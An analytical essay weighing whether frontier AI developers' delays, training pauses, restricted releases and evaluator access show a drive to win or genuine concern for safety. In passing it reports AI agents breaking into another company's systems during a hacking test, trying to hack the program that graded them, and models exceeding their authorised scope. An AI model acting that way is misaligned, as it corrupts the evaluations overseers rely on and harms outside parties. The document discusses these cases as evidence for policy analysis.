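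The promise to admit evaluators is better evidence of a company's aims than the rest. It took effect whether or not rivals did the same, and it makes cheating on a later agreement easier to detect, which a company that planned to cheat wouldn't want. It also has commercial uses, since customers and regulators may trust a company more if outsiders can inspect it.

In a broader OpenAI statement on 30 November, Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, rejected "a race in which one company should emerge as the sole winner", according to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*. They added that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than lose human control of the future. A win-maximiser that counted only safe wins could sincerely make the second claim but not the first, though any developer that wanted to avoid alarming regulators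 could make both.

### Anthropic's delays

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) claimed on 30 November that Anthropic had often given up revenue or "substantial chunks" of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. For example, it held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, quotes his estimate that this probably lost the company "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Holding a model back delays revenue, but if the company can use the model in its own research, its technical lead may not shrink.

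The November essay announced a delay to an earlier stage of development. Anthropic postponed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next leading model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The delay was meant to improve the security of the model's weights and its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as intended. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. He called six weeks "very substantial" when leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

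This looks like a developer accepting a lower chance of winning while the race is close, which a payoff-maximiser might do and a win-maximiser wouldn't. But part of the purpose was to stop thieves from taking the weights, and a win-maximiser might also wait for that reason, as in the example of theft. Smaller-scale research also continued and will make up some of the lost time, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). However, the same article reports that Anthropic moved dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to safety, security and monitoring, and was moving more than 100 others. If those transfers last, they will slow Anthropic's development.

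Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date, so nobody can check the delay. The objection is fair, but Anthropic had already told investors, in the prospectus for its share sale filed on 26 October, that it had put off pretraining a new model for more than a month, and listed this among the risks to its business. Companies face legal penalties for misleading investors, so the prospectus makes it more likely that the delay happened, though it doesn't show why Anthropic delayed.

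Investors could be part of the motive. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, 11 days before the essay. They rose about 7% on the morning of the announcement, so investors evidently didn't see the delay as a disaster, but index funds had to buy the shares that day. Tech Trenches also notes that Anthropic had released new models on 9 November. The company has since paused general releases of new frontier models until it can better detect misuse, which may reduce its later sales.

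Anthropic also stopped using each new frontier model for capabilities research during the first 14 days after training, with safety work exempt. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the wait could grow. This rule limits internal use, which matters most to a developer trying to win, but the delay is small. If a new model makes research 30% faster than its predecessor did, 14 days of work with the old model would take about 11 with the new one, so Anthropic loses about three days per generation. On the same assumption, the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants Congress to impose on every developer would delay research by 14 to 21 days. A win-maximiser might accept the shorter delay to help get the law passed, if it expected the law to slow its rivals more.

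### OpenAI's pauses and restricted releases

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test of their hacking skills. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company then paused some of its frontier training for two weeks before resuming smaller-scale work under stricter controls. It held back certain larger runs for future versions of its Astra model until it had set new safety requirements, and restarted the main one on 28 August.

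Astra then became the first model that OpenAI classed as "Critical" in cybersecurity, because it could find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without human guidance. OpenAI delayed parts of its development and release, and gave only a small group of testers access to its advanced hacking abilities. The testers include the US government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure, according to Fortune (2026).

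The restricted release is weak evidence about OpenAI's aim. A payoff-maximiser would want to avoid the harm and lawsuits that could follow if criminals used the model. A win-maximiser would lose little by restricting the release, because it could still sell the ordinary version and use the full one itself. A company short of chips might also prefer to start with few users, but that wouldn't explain why OpenAI restricted one particular kind of work.

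Pausing training is harder to explain as a way of winning, because it stops the work that produces the next model. OpenAI did so again in September, when it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), OpenAI later said that the pause had come at a "real competitive cost" and that it was making such decisions without knowing whether rivals followed comparable standards. If that is accurate, the pause didn't depend on what rivals did, unlike most of the policies and offers described above.

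A developer that cared only about winning could still have paused. According to Amodei, the agents in the July attack also tried to hack the program that graded them, and a developer that trains on corrupted grades may get a worse model. Another break-in could have led a court or a government to stop OpenAI for much longer. Fixing the problem also improved the product. In tests that tempted models to attack nearby security systems instead of doing their assigned task, OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol tried to 56% of the time and Astra never did.

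OpenAI also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra planned for October. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. A company that cancels a release loses revenue and perhaps customers, but it can keep its place in the race if it continues research with the model. A model that exceeds its authority is dangerous inside the company too, so a developer worried about disaster would also restrict its own use of the model.

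### Withholding products, showing results and opening weights

Safe Superintelligence, which the former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in June 2024, has gone furthest in giving up revenue. It said at its launch that it would sell nothing until its first product, a safe superintelligence, was ready. In a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutskever said the plan might change if development took a long time, and that there was value in letting the world see powerful AI at work.

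A win-maximiser with enough money from investors could choose the original plan, because serving customers uses chips and staff that could go into research. So could a payoff-maximiser that expected the final prize to be worth far more than any earlier sales. The company said its reason was to protect safety work from commercial pressure. All three motives predict years without a product. But if a rival were about to finish first, a win-maximiser would cut its safety work, and a developer with the company's stated aim wouldn't.

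OpenAI, by contrast, has published mathematics from a model it hasn't released. Alberto treats the solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the motion of fluids, as the best evidence that OpenAI and Anthropic are ahead of everyone else. Such results can attract researchers and investors while revealing little to rivals about how to build the model, so both aims favour publication. The decision to publish may also reflect scientists' ordinary wish to share their work.

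OpenAI's decision to publish its progress on perplexity may reveal more about its aims. Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts text, and OpenAI calls it the closest thing it has to a model's IQ. OpenAI acknowledged that the figures were commercially sensitive. A company in the lead may gain from publishing such figures if they discourage its rivals, but one that is behind would show its weakness. If OpenAI fell behind and kept publishing, that would be better evidence that it wants common standards than the first set of figures.

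Followers such as Xiaomi and Mistral publish open weights, as most of the motives discussed earlier would lead a follower to do. Their conduct would reveal more about their aims if they took the lead. A win-maximiser would then close its best models, unless outsiders' contributions helped it more than they helped its rivals. A developer that earned its money from services around an open model might keep it open and accept a smaller lead.

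### Why one decision identifies so little

Suppose an outsider thinks a company is equally likely to be a win-maximiser or a payoff-maximiser. A win-maximiser would restrict a model like Astra 80% of the time, for legal or commercial reasons, and a payoff-maximiser 90% of the time. Seeing the restriction raises the probability that the company is a payoff-maximiser only from 50% to 53%. Five such decisions would raise it to 64% if they were independent, but real decisions seldom are. Several of OpenAI's, for example, followed from one break-in. A single pause that 50% of payoff-maximisers but only 5% of win-maximisers would make raises the probability to 91%.

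The difficulty is that outsiders don't know these percentages. They depend on how many other reasons a company had, and each of those reasons predicts a somewhat different pattern:

| Other reason for restraint | Pattern to look for |
|---|---|
| Law | Companies under the same rule change at about the same time |
| Liability | Restraint is strongest where a victim could sue |
| Security | The delay ends once the weights are better protected |
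| Computing limits | Access widens when new chips arrive |
| Investors | Announcements cluster around share sales and funding rounds |
| Reputation | A company does more in public than in private |

Law explains some published commitments. OpenAI, for example, has a separate governance framework that sets out how its practices meet California's frontier AI law and the European Union's code of practice. Reputation can also help a company win. Amodei writes that many recruits chose Anthropic for its responsible practices, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He hopes rivals will copy the practices, but a company that only wanted to win could adopt them just to attract recruits.

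A company may also have no single aim, because the managers, staff or shareholders who prevail on one decision may lose the next. Mowshowitz (2026), a blogger who favours stronger regulation, judges in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing to its near-term disadvantage and sometimes doesn't, and that circumstances sometimes leave it no choice. That record fits a company that values both winning and safety and trades one against the other.

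The best evidence of such a trade would be restraint that put the company at a disadvantage and that it never advertised, because unadvertised restraint would not improve its reputation. Outsiders rarely see such restraint. Evaluators inside a company could see it if they knew the original training schedule as well as the delay. They could also report what the company did with its best models while customers were waiting for them.
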